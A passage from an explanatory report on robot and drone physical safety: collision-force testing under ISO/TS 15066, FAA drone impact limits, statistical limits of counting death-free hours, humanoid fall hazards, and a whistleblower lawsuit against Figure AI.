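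Failure rates cover parts that break, but not a fence in the wrong place or a badly chosen speed. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a way to find such mistakes using a simulated worker who tries to get hurt. At each step, the worker makes one of 36 combinations of walking and leaning movements, and the program checks whether the worker's arm could reach the robot. Eight steps allow about 2.8 trillion sequences, which is too many to test them all, so a search algorithm gives higher scores to sequences that put the worker in danger.

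Huck and colleagues planted a safety flaw in each of six simulated workplaces. In 60 runs, their search missed the flaw once, while moving the simulated worker at random missed it seven times. The search is a promising way to find mistakes before anybody builds the workplace, but it can't show that no flaws remain, and a person still has to judge whether each simulated accident could really happen. They also calculated the force of each collision with the standard's formula, which measurements have cast doubt on.

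### Measuring a collision

Engineers check the force of a real collision by driving the robot into a device that uses a spring and a damper to imitate part of the human body. A sensor records the force, and software compares the initial peak to the limit for brief contact and the remaining force to the limit for sustained contact.

Before testing, the engineer has to decide whether the limit for brief contact or the one for sustained contact applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that *ISO/TS 15066*, the standard for collaborative robots, defines these two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place the difference is whether the body part can recoil, while in another the duration of the contact matters too. Suppose a robot hits a hand lying on a table, detects the collision and backs away at once. The table kept the hand from recoiling, which suggests sustained contact,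 but the contact was brief. This case is common because many collaborative robots now back away after a collision.

The speed limit depends heavily on whether the engineer treats the hand as free or trapped. For the UR10e robot, the formula gives a limit of 1.25 metres per second for an ordinary brief impact on a free hand. If the hand is treated as trapped, the limit falls to 0.28 metres per second, even with the same 280-newton limit for brief contact.

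Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots at the lower speeds. They didn't try the higher ones because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their device could take.

| Robot | Speed limit, free hand (m/s) | Speed limit, trapped hand (m/s) | Force at the trapped-hand speed, centre of workspace (N) | Same speed, farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 1.25 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
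| Franka Emika | 1.29 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

At the centre of the workspace, all four robots exceeded the 280-newton limit even at the cautious speed, the Techman by about half. Farther out, the same robots hit less hard at the same speeds, and three of them stayed within the limit.

A better estimate of the robot's mass made the formula's speed limit less safe. For the Franka Emika robot, the researchers also calculated the effective mass from its posture, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. This gave 2.9 kg instead of 5.5 kg, so the formula allowed a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the measured force rose to 413 newtons. The standard's crude, higher estimate had partly offset another error. Kirschner and colleagues think a good model would also need the robot's sensitivity to contact and its braking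 distance, which the formula leaves out. This seems right, because a robot that keeps pushing until it detects the hand adds force that a sliding block wouldn't.

(They also report that the formula is far too cautious for a person's back. That result is hard to trust, because several of the speeds printed for the back are the same as those for the hand, and the formula would give much higher ones.)

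These results favour measuring the force over calculating it. But a measurement shows only that the robot keeps to the force limit against the test device's spring. The evidence that the limit protects a person comes from the pain experiments, which have gaps that these measurements can't fill.

### Why the standard approves the application

The same Techman arm, moving at the same speed, hit with 427 newtons in one place and 292 in another. A gripper, a load or a nearby wall would also change the result. The manufacturer can't know these conditions when it sells the arm. ISO (2025) therefore treats the robot as partly completed machinery in Part 1 of the standard and covers the finished system in Part 2. This fits the rule, quoted in Packaging News' *What's in a name?*, that only an application can count as collaborative.

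An application here means the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has separate clauses on setting the payload, preventing people from being trapped and handling a loss of power.

This approach suits a factory, where a robot may do one job for months, but it is slow even there. Kirschner and colleagues needed nearly an hour to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, so three positions and two body parts would take about five hours, not counting measurements of how the pressure spreads. The engineer has to repeat the work whenever somebody changes the workstation. To save time, Kirschner and colleagues propose maps of the forces a robot produces at different speeds and places, which would give the engineer a good speed at which to start testing.

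A household robot changes tasks every few minutes. It carries a cup, then a pan, then a knife, past an adult at the table and a toddler on the floor. Nobody could test all those combinations, so its designers would have to test the worst ones and make the robot refuse anything outside the tested range. ISO 10218 (*Robotics*, 2025) provides no method for this because it excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and machines that lift people.

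### A limit written in terms of injury

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how badly a drone may injure somebody it falls on, rather than the force of the impact. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* sets two limits for drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds and have no airworthiness certificate. In Category 2, an impact must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. Category 3 raises this to 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 joules, but pilots may not fly these drones over open-air crowds or, outside restricted sites, keep one hovering over a bystander. The eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* shows that the higher limit still applied in June 2026.

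Both categories also ban exposed rotating parts that would cut through skin. The ban resembles setting a pressure limit alongside a force limit, since a propeller can do serious damage with little energy.

The FAA chose to limit injury because a drone bends and breaks when it hits someone, and so transfers only part of its energy. The research alliance ASSURE ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 kinds of drone and various other objects. The researchers used crash-test dummies first, then compared the results with tests on dead bodies. They also used wooden blocks to find out what a rigid object does at each energy.

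The FAA calculated from these results that a DJI Phantom 3, a common camera drone, hitting a head in one orientation would need 130 foot-pounds of energy to injure it as badly as a rigid object with 11. It would need 220 to match a rigid object with 25. The ratio is about twelve in the first case and nine in the second, so no single conversion factor would work. Small differences in how the drone hit the head also changed the results a lot.

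A manufacturer can choose how to show that its drone complies, as long as the FAA accepts the method. The standards body ASTM describes four:

- Show from flight data that the drone never has more than 54 foot-pounds of energy on impact, which avoids crash tests.
- Hit a simplified head with the drone. This is cheaper than using a full dummy, but the stiffer setup can exaggerate the injury.
- Hit a full crash-test dummy and compare the readings with injury limits from car safety.
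- Hit a dummy with the drone and with a rigid object, and check that the drone's readings are lower.

Virginia Tech's *Means of compliance* describes a version of the last method, which the FAA approves in *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft* as one way to meet the rule. Engineers first work out how the drone is likely to fail and how fast it would fall, using a wind tunnel for the speed if necessary. They then run impact tests with the drone and with rigid objects at 11 and 25 foot-pounds, and test the propellers on artificial skin. The process takes three to four months and uses about ten drones.

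Comparing two impacts on the same dummy cancels out some of the error. If the dummy's neck is too stiff, for example, it distorts both readings. The comparison still depends on what the engineers measure. The FAA based its Phantom figures on the Head Injury Criterion, which could miss a broken cheekbone. The agency expects manufacturers to use several injury scales where necessary.

The drone tests don't protect everyone equally, and a drone could pass them and still kill a baby. When critics asked about children and old people, the FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound figure averages the risk across different groups. ASTM states that its tests are not meant to simulate the worst possible impact on the most vulnerable people.

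The limits also cover only how severe an impact is, not how often drones fall. Several commenters objected, and the FAA answered that it judges reliability when it certifies aircraft as airworthy. It also added a separate category for certified drones. That division of work is reasonable, but it means the dummy test doesn't measure how likely a drone is to kill someone.

A similar rule for robots would reward padding and flexible arms, which a simple cap on kinetic energy does not account for. It would work best for brief blows. A falling drone transfers no more energy once it has stopped, but a robot can keep pushing somebody against a wall, so regulators would need a separate test for clamping.

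### How many hours without a death?

To show that a robot rarely kills for any reason, a manufacturer might simply run many robots and count the deaths. Suppose the robots kill at a constant average rate of r deaths per hour. The chance of seeing no deaths in n hours is

e^(−rn)

If rn is 3, this chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a test without deaths even less likely. So after n hours without a death, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

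3/n

Showing that the death rate is below one in ten million per hour would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. One robot running day and night would need more than 3,400 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would need nearly three and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Even this result would give weak assurance of safety for a robot that sells well. At one death in ten million hours, 10,000 robots in constant use would kill about nine people a year. Because 3/n never reaches zero, no test of this kind can show that a robot never kills.

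The calculation also assumes that the robots and their surroundings stay the same. A software update could change the rate, so strictly the count of hours should restart after each one. A manufacturer that tests a thousand robots and updates them every month would never get past about 730,000 hours, which is only enough to show that the rate is below about four per million hours.

Ordinary hours also contain few of the situations that matter most. If each home has a kitchen fire once in 300 years, thirty million hours would include only about 11 fires. Even if the robots killed nobody in any of them, the manufacturer could not rule out a chance as high as about 24% that a robot kills somebody in a given fire.

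Staging the danger is much more efficient. If the manufacturer set up 300 realistic kitchen fires with dummies, and no robot trapped a dummy, it could put the chance of a robot trapping someone below about 1% per fire. The same approach would work for falls, medicines and bathtubs. But it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and the results are only as reliable as the staging is realistic. A search like the one Huck and colleagues used could suggest more situations, though theirs looks only for hard collisions and would miss other dangers, such as a cup of bleach.

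### When switching off is dangerous

Most safety functions for a robot arm work by stopping it. If the arm has a firm base and brakes in its joints, cutting the power usually leaves it in place. But a two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

A 60 kg, 1.7-metre-tall robot that topples like a rigid pole releases about 500 joules, roughly 300 times the 1.6 joules that a trapped chest may absorb under the standard for collaborative robots. Its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which might soften the fall, but a toddler underneath could still die.

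Limiting the robot's force could also make it fall. When it stands on one foot, it presses on the floor with about 590 newtons, and it has to push harder to recover from a stumble. A cap of 140 newtons on every contact would prevent it from standing. Its designers therefore have to allow large forces at the feet, even though a foot can come down on somebody's hand.

When a fault occurs, it is safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before it switches off. This takes a few seconds and requires working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may have caused the fault. Designers would therefore need to show that this backup is reliable too. They could instead use a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, or keep people farther away than the robot could fall, although distance isn't an option for a robot that has to hand people things.

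The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has clauses on stability and loss of power, but it isn't designed for this problem. Ferraro and colleagues describe its subject as industrial manipulators on a fixed base or a mobile platform, so a humanoid sold for home use falls outside it. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer, argues that the United States has no coherent set of rules for such machines. Even so, around the end of 2025, 1X Technologies began selling its NEO humanoid for $20,000, and Unitree started shipping a model priced at $4,900.

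A lawsuit against Figure AI, another humanoid company, shows how little outsiders may know about how much force a robot can exert. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, alleges that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" his safety plan in the month it closed a large investment round. TecnoAndroid's *Figure AI* reports his claim that internal tests showed forces that could cause extremely serious injuries. Figure AI says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

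Even if Gruendel is right about the skull, that alone wouldn't make Figure's robots unusual. Haddadin and colleagues estimated that a 54 kg industrial robot could fracture a trapped forehead at 2 metres per second. How reliably the controller prevents such a blow matters more. To judge that, an outsider would need the test results, including the speed, the shape of the part that hit, whether the test head could recoil, and which safety functions were switched on.
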